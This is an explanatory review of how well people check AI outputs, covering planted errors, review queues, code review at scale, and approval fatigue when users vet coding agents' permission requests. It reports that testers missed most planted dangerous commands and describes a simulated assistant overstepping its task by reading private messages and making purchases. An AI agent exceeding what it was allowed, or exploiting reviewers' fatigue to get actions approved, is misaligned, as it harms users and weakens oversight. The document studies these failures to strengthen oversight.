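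In the study, planting did not clearly beat a second reader, which is a demanding comparison. The study can't rule out an effect of planting on discrimination, because only 14 people searched the images in each experiment and the two conditions had different rules for confirming a target. Chen and Howe themselves cite two studies with more encouraging results, one of baggage screeners and one of cervical screeners. In both, a burst of displays in which targets were common improved discrimination and made people more willing to report a target. However, Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen displays.

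They also describe an earlier experiment that supports Becker and colleagues' finding about resemblance. People found a rare tool more often when another tool was common. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of displays did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

### Extra work, false alarms and escapes

If planted items come on top of the real ones, planting in a share ρ of all items adds ρ/(1 − ρ) reviews for each real output. Planting then pays only if the rise in detection, ΔD, satisfies

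q × ΔD × L > c × ρ/(1 − ρ)

With a review cost of $4 and a loss of $2,000 per error, as in the first example, planting errors in 5% of items costs about 21 cents per real output. At an error rate of 1%, planting has to raise detection by just over one percentage point to pay for itself. At 0.1%, it has to raise detection by more than ten points. These figures exclude the cost of bonuses and of paying someone to write convincing errors. Becker and colleagues' gains of about 8 points would not be enough at 0.1%, and they came from planting errors in a much larger share of items. If the organisation adds planted items without adding reviewers, reviewers also have less time for each real output.

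False alarms may cost more than the extra reviews. The ideal-observer formula gives a rough estimate of how many there would be if planting errors makes reviewers act as if errors were more common. The next table is for 10,000 real outputs, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 who responds to the overall share of errors, including planted ones.

| How the reviewer weighs mistakes | Share of items with a planted error | Real errors caught | False alarms |
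|---|---|---|---|
| Misses and false alarms equally bad | None | 28 | 10 |
| Misses and false alarms equally bad | 5% | 56 | 90 |
| Misses 20 times as bad | None | 73 | 290 |
| Misses 20 times as bad | 5% | 91 | 1,230 |

Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad for the organisation as a false alarm. Planting errors is then very useful with a reviewer who treats the two as equally bad, because each extra error caught brings only about three more false alarms. With a reviewer who already weighs them correctly, each extra error caught brings about 52 more false alarms, so planting does more harm than good. An organisation should therefore find out whether its reviewers are too reluctant to object before it plants errors to make them object more often. Penalising false alarms on ordinary items would limit the damage, but it would also discourage some correct objections.

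Organisations can avoid most of the extra reviews by planting errors in outputs that need review anyway, much as airports add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. But a planted error could then reach a customer. If 500 of 10,000 outputs contain a planted error and reviewers catch 80%, they will miss 100 planted errors, compared with about 20 real ones. The software therefore has to keep the original output and restore it after every test, whether or not the reviewer noticed the change. Someone should then review the restored output, because a reviewer who finds the planted error may stop before reaching a real one.

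## Review queues and approval requests from AI agents

Planting errors and raising the review rate both give reviewers more items to examine. If items arrive faster than reviewers can check them, outputs wait in a queue, and the delay does harm even when the AI was right. The review calculations so far do not include this harm. It is likely to matter most where AI produces work quickly and a few experienced people have to check it, as in software development.

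### Waiting for a reviewer

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team whose tasks arrive at random. The team can do a task by hand, or have an AI system draft it using almost no human time and then review the draft. The chance of catching an error rises with review time, with diminishing returns, along the same curve as in Lijo's model, except that some errors may be impossible to find however long the reviewer looks. Missed errors come back to the same team later as rework.

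A standard result in queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, gives the average time a task waits before anyone starts on it:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time per task

Here ρ is the share of time the team is busy, and c² is the variance of the time per task divided by the square of its average. The first factor is 1 when the team is busy half the time, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. It climbs steeply because a team can clear a backlog only in its spare time. If several tasks arrive together, a team with 5% of its time to spare takes about twice as long to catch up as a team with 10%.

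The second factor is there because one long task holds up everything behind it. AI can make the time per task less predictable, since most drafts need only a short review but a few come back as long repairs. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand, with little variation. With AI, every draft gets a 30-minute review, and 15% of drafts return with rework that averages two hours and 20 minutes. The average task then takes 51 minutes, 21 of them for rework. Applying the formula to a team that can supply one hour of attention per hour gives these waits:

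| Tasks arriving per 100 hours | Average wait, by hand | Average wait, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 76 | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 90 | 5.0 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 95 | 10.5 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 110 | Grows without limit | 13.8 hours |

AI saves nine minutes per task at every workload. When the workload is low, it still makes people wait longer, because the team already had spare time and occasional repairs cause delays. The time saved matters more when the team is close to capacity.

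### Shorter checks in a longer queue

Lijo's model includes only the time spent checking a task. In a busy queue, each minute of checking also delays every task behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewer accounts for this delay and follows the same rule as Lijo's, but with the break-even error rate multiplied by the total time lost per minute of checking.

Lijo's example had a break-even rate of 0.85%. If congestion triples the cost of a minute, the rate rises to about 2.5%. The reviewer now skips a draft with a 2% chance of error, which previously got 4.3 minutes. A draft with a 10% chance of error gets 6.9 minutes instead of 12.3, so D falls from 92% to 75%. The reviewer is making a sensible trade between errors and delays, and is no more tired or careless than before.

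The effect can be large when drafts get riskier. Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workflows that receive the same number of drafts, but the second has a higher share of risky ones. We calculate from their settings that about 40% of drafts contain an error in the first workflow and 69% in the second. The reviewer's threshold for checking a draft rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. Average review time falls by about a third, D falls from roughly 77% to 54%, and the share of drafts with an escaped error more than triples, from 9% to 32%. The reviewer catches a smaller share of errors when they are more common because more errors mean more work, whereas people in the visual search experiments caught a larger share of targets when targets were common.

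This probably overstates how far a well-informed reviewer would cut back. Bartolucci and Vivo hold the loss from an escaped error constant as the team's time becomes more valuable, even though rework takes up some of that time. In the riskier workflow, an hour is worth about 1.3 units and an escaped error leads to 1.5 hours of rework. The rework alone therefore accounts for almost 2 units, which is the entire loss the reviewer assumes from an escaped error.

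If the reviewer accounted for rework time correctly, a long queue would justify only a limited cut in checking. The first minute of checking saves more than a minute of rework whenever the chance of an error exceeds κ (the average time it takes to find an error) divided by the length of the rework. With a κ of five minutes and two hours of rework, that threshold is about 4%. Skipping drafts riskier than that makes the queue longer, so a team should check them however long the queue is.

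In the table's last row, the team gets 110 tasks per 100 hours and needs 93.5 hours to handle them, so it may have little slack. Suppose reviewers try to catch up by cutting each review from 30 minutes to 20, and the share of drafts that come back rises from 15% to 25%. Rework then averages 35 minutes per task instead of 21. The team now needs 101 hours for every 100 it has, so the queue, which was long but stable, keeps growing.

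### When AI relieves an overloaded team

A team is overloaded when tasks arrive faster than it can do them by hand. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI relieves it only if

review time + (chance of an escaped error × rework time) < time to do the task by hand

A draft produced quickly can still take more human time than it saves. If a draft appeared in seconds but needed a 45-minute review and had a 12% chance of causing 140 minutes of rework, it would take about 62 minutes of human time on average, slightly more than the hour it replaced.

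With 110 tasks per 100 hours, doing everything by hand takes 110 hours. Using AI saves nine minutes per task, so the team must also use it for at least 61% of tasks to get below 100 hours, and for more than that to keep waits reasonable. If escaped errors affect customers or another department instead of the team, the team's own records will make AI look better than it is.

Bartolucci and Vivo did not fit their model to a real team. The model has a single pool of interchangeable reviewers who find errors equally quickly all day, so it leaves out fatigue and habit. Its assumption that the number of tasks stays fixed is the most likely to fail, because people who can produce work faster tend to submit more.

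### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Programmers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before the changes are merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal in ten months, and by then about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

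The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The number that got a written comment grew about 1.7-fold, not much more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved twice as many pull requests without comment. We would expect this from the queueing model when the work triples and the amount of careful attention hardly changes. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so counting pull requests understates the extra load.

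After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. That figure excludes the wait before the first review, which is what Bartolucci and Vivo's formula describes. The AI-written requests also drew about 9% more comments, so they may have taken longer because they were harder to review.

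The study found no sign that more defects got through. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are coarse. Neither covers outages or code that becomes hard to maintain, and developers may have put the AI label on safer changes. If the measures did track the escape rate well, they would suggest that automated review had made up for the lost human attention, or that AI-written code had fewer errors to begin with. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. We can't calculate D from their data, because nobody knows how many defects the reviewers saw and missed.

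*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that after projects adopted GitHub's automated Copilot reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Human contributors submitted many more pull requests in the first month, which could explain part of the increase.

Reviewers' accounts are less reassuring than the company's revert figures. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) links fatigue and shallow or missed reviews to the growing volume and to developers who take little responsibility for AI-written code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 26% of the reviewers surveyed called low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers a major problem. Such surveys measure how reviewers feel about the work, and people who dislike the change may be more likely to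 answer.

### A simulated limit on approval requests

AI coding agents take actions such as running commands, deleting files and installing software. Many ask for permission first, which makes the user a reviewer with a few seconds to spot a dangerous action among many routine ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which Claude Code users gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

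Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how such fatigue would change the best number of requests. Turan wrote 125 possible agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 83 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. An AI model scored each action's risk, and the simulation sent actions that scored above a threshold to a reviewer.

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until requests reach a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. A high review threshold lets dangerous actions run without review, while a low one uses up the reviewer's attention on harmless actions.

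| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the reviewer can reliably handle 25 requests, sending 80 actions for review instead of all 125 would stop about 12 more of the 83 dangerous ones. Even the best policy sends more than three times as many requests as the reviewer can reliably handle, because the AI's risk scores are too inaccurate to rely on for the rest.

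The simulation involved no people, and Turan assumed the fall in reliability instead of measuring it. It therefore shows what would happen if reviewers tired in this way, but gives no evidence that they do. The labels are also one author's judgment. When Turan had an AI model label the same actions in the roles of three reviewers, it called 45 of them safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, a far higher share than a real user would probably see.

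As Turan acknowledges, the idea comes from earlier work. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, introduced FALCON, a system that decides whether an AI model or a human expert should handle each case. Earlier systems of this kind treated the expert's accuracy as constant. FALCON counts the cases it has already sent to the expert and learns by trial and error when to send another, within limits on the expert's total share of cases.

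Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON with simulated experts, whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one example, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. When FALCON and systems that ignored fatigue gave the expert the same share of the cases, FALCON was more accurate, including with experts whose fatigue curves it had not been trained on. But the tests relied on Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about how fatigue works.

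The shape of the curve comes from psychological research, and one example given is a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day. One case can't establish a trend, and the English mammography readers showed no significant fall in cancer detection over 200 cases. A system that assumed a steep decline would take cases away from those readers without good reason.

### What a 97% approval rate means

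Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many are clicking without reading. They may be, but the approval rate can't show it. If a share q of requests is dangerous, and users reject a share D of those and a share f of the safe ones, then

approval rate = 1 − qD − (1 − q)f

If 1% of requests are dangerous, a user who rejects all of them and 2% of the safe ones approves about 97% of requests, and so does a user who rejects 3% of the safe ones and none of the dangerous ones. The approval rate puts an upper limit on D only when dangerous requests are more common than rejections. If 10% of requests were dangerous, users who rejected 3% of all requests could catch at most 30% of the dangerous ones.

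Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests that users can be selective, but they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. They are less likely to have such a preference when the request is to list the files in a folder.

Measuring D requires knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but weren't told which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

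These results are much stronger evidence of poor detection than the approval rate. If the testers rejected about 3% of safe requests, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests in general, their d′ was only about 0.8. Late in a session, they would have been hardly more likely to reject a dangerous command than a safe one. The results also don't fit Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Even early in a session, the testers caught a smaller share than the simulation's exhausted reviewer.

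Anthropic published the study to justify a change to its product. The testers had less to lose than real users because they worked in a test environment, where they would not have borne the consequences of a deleted database. The decline during sessions could come from fatigue, habit after dozens of harmless requests, or differences between the people who had long and short sessions. Anthropic does not report randomly assigning the number of earlier requests.

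People detected dangerous requests much better than the testers did in an experiment with fewer requests, more of which were dangerous. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people who did not work in software to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 60% of those seven actions and allowed 94% of the actions that the task required. They approved about 73% of all requests, a lower rate than that of Claude Code's users. Some of them may have welcomed the extra actions, since 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

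Yan's experiment provides no evidence that fewer requests make people more careful. For a second group, an AI model approved eight of the safe actions, leaving ten requests for people to review, seven of them for actions that went too far. This group blocked 54% of those seven, slightly less than the group that saw all 18 requests, though the difference could easily be due to chance. However, 18 requests in a couple of minutes are probably too few to tire anyone.

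### Experience and automatic approval

As people gain experience with coding agents, many stop reviewing individual actions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from Anthropic's usage data that new users of Claude Code automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which may be a better use of their attention. But users who approve everything in advance have no requests to reject, so they have to interrupt more often to exercise the same control. Interrupting also comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible.

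Reviewing an AI agent's code carefully does not seem to make developers careful with its approval requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the AI's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to do this than those who had not (70% against 43%), and a similar gap remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. These are self-reports, and developers may approve some types of action quickly because those actions are harmless in their setting.

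Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that scrutiny depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A tool that learns from approvals a user gave while tired could stop asking about the actions that most need review.

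In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. An AI classifier checks each action and blocks those it considers risky. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, users go back to approving actions themselves. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. Anthropic doesn't report what share of the safe commands the classifier blocked, so we can't tell whether it distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones better than the testers did.

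The same study gives a rough idea of what a person would add as a second check. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected six of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands the classifier caught. People and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, so using the testers' average D of 13.6% would overstate the value of adding a person by a factor of more than two. People might check more carefully if they saw only a few requests a day, but the study did not test that.

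## The optimal review rate when detection responds

If D falls when errors are rare or when reviewers have more to examine, both the best review rate and the error rate at which review stops being worthwhile will change. The functional forms and numbers below are illustrations, because none of the studies described so far measured both effects on D in the same reviewers.

### The best load

Suppose an AI system produces N outputs a day and m reviewers examine a share r of them, so each reviewer has a load of w = rN/m. The daily value of review is

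Nr[qL·D(q, w) − c]

Giving each reviewer one more output has two effects. The extra review is worth qLD − c, but the heavier load lowers detection on all the reviewer's other outputs. If D falls by η% when load rises by 1%, this second effect costs qLDη. The organisation should therefore add work until qLD − c = qLDη, which gives

D(1 − η) = c/(qL)

The left-hand side is the change in total errors caught when reviewers examine more outputs, divided by the number of errors in the added outputs. When η is above 1, this ratio is negative, so reviewers who examine more outputs catch fewer errors in total.

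In the first example, each error cost $2,000 and each review $4. Suppose now that D = D₀e^(−w/100), where D₀ is the detection probability at a very light load. Then η = w/100, so catches peak at 100 outputs a day. We either hold D₀ at 0.8 or let it fall as errors become rarer, using D₀ = 0.8q/(q + 0.01), where q is the error rate. This formula gives a D₀ close to 0.8 when errors are common and 0.4 when the error rate is 1%.

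The table is for ten reviewers and 1,000 outputs a day. Reviewing everything would give each reviewer a load of 100 outputs a day, so the best load is also the best review rate in percent.

| Error rate | D₀ | Best load | D at best load | Daily value at best load | Daily value of reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 | 88 | 33% | $25,700 | $25,400 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 56 | 46% | $2,900 | $1,900 |
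| 5% | Falls with rarity | 86 | 28% | $20,800 | $20,500 |
| 1% | Falls with rarity | 31 | 29% | $580 | −$1,060 |

The exact load hardly matters when errors are common, but it can decide whether review is worth doing at all when they are rare. In the last row, reviewing everything would catch about 1.5 errors a day instead of 0.9, but the extra catches would save $1,100 while the extra reviewing would cost $2,740.

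If detection falls as errors become rarer, the break-even error rate, below which review is not worthwhile, also rises. With D₀ fixed at 0.8, the break-even rate is 0.25%, as in the original example. If D₀ falls with rarity, it is about 0.64%, even with a very light load.

The same ten reviewers would catch about a quarter fewer errors in total if they examined 2,000 outputs a day than if they examined 1,000. It's unclear how often real reviewers have so much work that examining more outputs lowers the total number of errors they catch. The results for cervical screeners, based on the number of abnormal slides they found per day, imply an η of about 0.75 with ThinPrep and almost 1 with FocalPoint. The rescreening results for ThinPrep imply only about 0.4. For patent examiners, the earlier rough estimate of D implies about 0.8, assuming that junior examiners miss nothing. All these figures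 are uncertain, but they suggest that an extra review can catch far fewer errors than the average one. If η is 0.75, an organisation that uses its average D to decide on one more review will overestimate the errors that review catches by a factor of four.

Tiredness alone can't push η above 1. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues and Turan, detection depends on how many items the reviewer has already examined, so adding an item at the end of the day doesn't reduce detection on the earlier ones. D(1 − η) is then the chance of catching an error in that last item, which can't be negative. For η to exceed 1, extra items must reduce the attention given to the others, as when a reviewer speeds up to finish on time. Turan's reviewer can still catch fewer dangerous actions when asked to approve more, because the additional requests are less risky and some come before the dangerous ones, leaving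 the reviewer more tired when those arrive.

### Fixed teams and new hires

The table suggests that reviewers should work faster when errors are common, which is true only if the team can't grow. With a fixed number of reviewers, each unreviewed output is a lost chance to catch an error, so spreading attention more thinly makes sense when errors are common. Bartolucci and Vivo found the same tendency in their queueing model.

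The result reverses if the organisation can hire freely. Suppose each reviewer costs $300 a day whatever the load, and D₀ is 0.8. The organisation should choose the load that maximises qLD − 300/w, the net value of reviewing one output. The best load is about 58 at an error rate of 1%, but only 22 at 5%, because thorough checks are worth more when errors are more common. If the reviewers are already on salary and have no other useful work, an extra review costs nothing, and the best load is 100 at any error rate.

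Naito suggests comparing reviewers' volume with their missed errors and capping the load below the point where misses begin to rise. This is a sensible precaution when an organisation can hire more reviewers or turn work away, but it would usually be too strict for a fixed team. In the first row of the table, D has fallen from 80% to 33% at the best load, yet a lower load would leave more errors in the finished work.

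Leaving reviewers to find the right pace themselves may not work well either. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, analysed how a diagnostic service should weigh the accuracy gained from another test against the delay to people who are waiting. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* later tested people on this kind of decision in a laboratory. They stopped gathering information too soon when few cases were waiting and too late when many were. They adjusted in the right direction but by too little, and had lower accuracy and higher delay costs than necessary.

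### Choosing which outputs to review

An organisation can also raise D by reviewing outputs that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the error rate is 1%, D₀ falls as errors become rarer, as before, and workload has no effect. Reviewers who examine every output catch 40% of the errors. If the riskiest fifth of outputs contains 80% of the errors, its error rate is 4%, and reviewers who examine only that fifth catch 64% of the errors in it, which is 51% of all errors.

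| Policy for 10,000 outputs | Reviews | Errors caught (of 100) | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything in one stream | 10,000 | 40 | $40,000 |
| Review the riskiest fifth | 2,000 | 51 | $94,400 |

With a constant D of 0.8, selection would reduce the number of errors caught from 80 to 64. It increases the number here only because reviewers become more alert when errors are more frequent. To catch as many errors as they would by examining everything, reviewers need a ranking that puts at least 65% of the errors in the riskiest fifth, though 44% is enough to match the net value of examining everything.

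Selecting the riskiest outputs for review helps even more when detection falls as workload rises. With ten reviewers, 1,000 outputs a day and the load formula from the first table, reviewing everything catches 15% of errors. Reviewing the riskiest fifth catches 42%, because each reviewer then examines 20 outputs instead of 100.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's. The second system probably gave better signals about which of its outputs were wrong.

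The riskiest outputs aren't always the best ones to review, because some errors are hard to fix even when a reviewer suspects them. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 144 answers for review from a set of 720, half of which were wrong. One method ranked the answers by the estimated chance of an error. The other multiplied that chance by how easily a reviewer could correct the error with the available evidence and by how serious the error was.

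Both methods selected nearly as many wrong answers as possible, but the second selected about 102 that could be corrected from the evidence, compared with 43 for the first. After those corrections, 72% of the wrong answers remained with the second method and 88% with the first.

Park and colleagues created the errors themselves and used fixed rules to decide which were correctable, so the test does not measure what human reviewers would fix. In a breakdown of one run, the second method selected almost all the answers with a wrong number but none that exaggerated the scope of a finding. When errors were weighted by seriousness, it left more error unreviewed than the first method did. An organisation that always sends reviewers the easily corrected errors may never find out how common the others are.

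The benefit from selection also depends on reviewers responding to the mix of outputs they receive. A fact-checking study gives some reason to doubt that they do. Agarwal and colleagues first measured how accurately people judged statements when shown different AI estimates of the chance that a statement was true. They then used these figures to predict accuracy under five policies for dividing the work between people and the AI. They assumed that a person's accuracy on a statement depended on the AI's estimate for that statement, and not on which other statements the person saw. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results of a second experiment.

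People made less effort when the AI was confident, but the effect was small. The best policy let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and gave the uncertain ones to people. This policy also selects which cases people review, but it works even if they become no more alert on the uncertain cases, because they were less accurate than the AI on the confident ones.

### Correct outputs that reviewers overturn

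To include false alarms in the formula, let f be the chance that a reviewer overturns a correct output, and K the cost of doing so. The value of one review is then

qLD − (1 − q)fK − c

At an error rate of 1% and a D of 0.4, a review prevents an average of $8 in losses and costs $4. If a mistaken objection costs only $10, because a colleague looks again and restores the output, review breaks even when reviewers object to about 40% of correct outputs. But if the reviewer's wrong answer goes straight to the customer and costs $2,000, review breaks even when reviewers overturn about one correct output in 500. At about twice that rate, the losses from overturned correct outputs would cancel the $8 benefit, so review would not be worthwhile even if it were free.

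*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* shows how often overruling an AI can go wrong. Clinicians first diagnosed ear disease from images alone and then saw the AI's answer. Their diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they switched to the AI's in 395 of those. Their final diagnosis was right in 96% of the cases where they switched, but in only 33 of the 104 where they did not. The AI may have been wrong in some of the other 71 too. If it was right in more than 33 of them, rejecting its answers caused more errors than it prevented. Experience did not solve the problem, since otology professors were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the AI's answer.

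These 104 cases were probably harder than average. The results also come from assisted diagnosis, where clinicians have already formed an opinion and may be reluctant to give it up. Someone who sees only a finished output may object less often.

As an AI system improves, more of its outputs are correct, so reviewers have fewer errors to fix and more chances to introduce them. People adopt a stricter criterion for objecting when errors are rare, which offers some protection because it reduces mistaken objections as well as catches. An organisation could lose that protection by encouraging reviewers to object more. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* sensibly recommends measuring both how often reviewers accept wrong outputs and how often they change correct ones. If only caught errors counted, a reviewer who changed every output would score well.

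### How review can unravel

Reviewers who choose how hard to check also need an estimate of the error rate, and the errors they find are an obvious source. If they assume these are all the errors, their estimate will be too low. They will then check less, find fewer errors and lower the estimate again.

We can follow this process in Lijo's model, where a reviewer who believes the error rate is x catches a share 1 − q†/x of errors, provided x is above the break-even rate q†. The reviewer therefore finds errors in a share q(1 − q†/x) of outputs, and takes that as the new estimate:

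x → q(1 − q†/x)

The estimate settles only when the two sides are equal, which gives x² − qx + qq† = 0. This equation has a real solution only when q is at least 4q†. If q is smaller, each estimate is lower than the last until the reviewer stops checking.

In Lijo's example q† is about 0.85%, so the reviewer eventually stops checking at any error rate below about 3.4%. In the next table, the reviewer starts out correctly believing that 3% of drafts contain an error and examines a large batch in each round.

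| Round | Believed error rate | Minutes per draft | D | Drafts in which the reviewer finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 6.3 | 72% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 4.7 | 61% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 3.8 | 53% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 3.2 | 47% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 2.6 | 40% | 1.2% |
| 6 | 1.2% | 1.7 | 29% | 0.9% |
| 7 | 0.9% | 0.2 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 0 | 0% | None |

The AI system is no better in the last round than in the first, but every error now gets through. Reviewing at the optimal rate would have saved about 6.4 minutes per draft, after subtracting the time spent checking. Yet anyone judging by the record of errors found would think the system had steadily improved.

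At higher error rates the same mistake does little damage. When 10% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer's estimate settles at about 9.1%, and they check almost as much as they should. But a reviewer whose estimate starts below about 0.9% will stop checking even at this error rate. So if reviewers stop checking after an AI system improves to a 3% error rate, and a bad software update then raises the rate to 10%, they will not find out from their own work.

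Chance can also start the process. A reviewer who checks 100 drafts in the first round has about an 11% chance of finding no errors, and might conclude there are none. Updating the estimate more gradually would reduce the influence of one such batch, but at an error rate of 3% the decline would continue, because the equation would still have no solution.

People are unlikely to follow these formulas closely, and the model assumes that reviewers make a rather crude mistake, which is to treat the error rate they find as the true rate. A reviewer who knew they caught 72% of errors could divide the 2.2% they found by 0.72 and recover the true 3%, but few reviewers know their own D.

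Learning can also fail when people do not make this mistake. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan, models someone who supervises a machine that advises on decisions such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor learns whether the advice was right only if they decide to act. Without a biopsy, they get no result, and their opinion of the machine stays the same. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that the supervisor may continue to overrule the machine occasionally forever without learning whether it is better than they are, or may wrongly conclude that it is.

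In their model, missing results leave the person's trust unchanged, but in the loop above every missed error counts as evidence that the AI is good. Both problems arise because the supervisor's decisions determine what the supervisor learns. In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), Gurkan recommends learning from the machine continually instead of selectively.

An independent audit breaks the loop because its measure of the error rate doesn't depend on what reviewers believe. Someone thoroughly checks a random sample, however good the system's record seems. In a sample of 300 drafts with a 3% error rate, the audit would find nine errors on average and would have less than a 1% chance of finding two or fewer. Reviewers who learned the result would have a reason to start checking again.

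The food-benefit program has had such a system for years. As Chohlas-Wood describes, states draw a random sample of households every month. Auditors re-examine the files, interview each household again and gather new information about its circumstances. The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's error rate. These audits take far more work than an ordinary check before payment, but they can find errors that a reviewer who sees only the file would miss.

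An organisation can also plant errors to estimate D, then use that estimate to correct its count of errors found. Customer complaints may reveal a problem too, but they come late and usually from people who lost money, so overpayments may never be reported.

### Three reasons why review may find little

If reviewers catch few errors, errors could be too rare to justify review. Suppose that 0.2% of outputs are wrong, each error costs $2,000 and reviewers catch 80% of errors. Each review then saves $3.20 on average but costs $4, so the organisation should stop reviewing.

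It could also mean that detection has fallen. If 0.5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch only 27% of the errors, each review saves about $2.70, which is again less than its $4 cost. If D were 80%, each review would save $8. The organisation should therefore see whether it can restore detection before abandoning review. A measure that brought D back to 80% would be worthwhile at up to $4 per output.

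In 10,000 reviews, the reviewers would catch 16 of the 20 errors that a thorough audit would find in the first case, and about 13 of the 50 it would find in the second.

Lijo gives an example where it was probably right to stop checking. In the experiment with AI reviewers, the drafting model made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. If the briefs are treated as independent, its true error rate was below 2.1% with 95% confidence, and a full check was worthwhile only above 4.5%. When the AI reviewer was given 20 of these briefs without the drafter's record, it checked every figure and corrected nothing. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model do the work alone.

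Much more evidence is needed when errors are serious enough to justify review even when they are rare. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates that it takes about 2,995 independent checks without an error to show that an error rate is below 0.1%. Invoices from the same supplier are not independent, because a system that reads one correctly will probably read the others correctly too. The number of invoices that must be checked can therefore be considerably higher.

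The choice is less clear for skin cancer. Britain's National Health Service now allows AI systems that assess skin cancer referrals to work without human review. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* examined what that review had added. Dermatologists reviewed 311 patients for whom the AI had suggested a diagnosis. They discharged 231 and sent 80 to in-person appointments, 35 of whom had biopsies. Four of the patients had a cancer that the AI had called benign.

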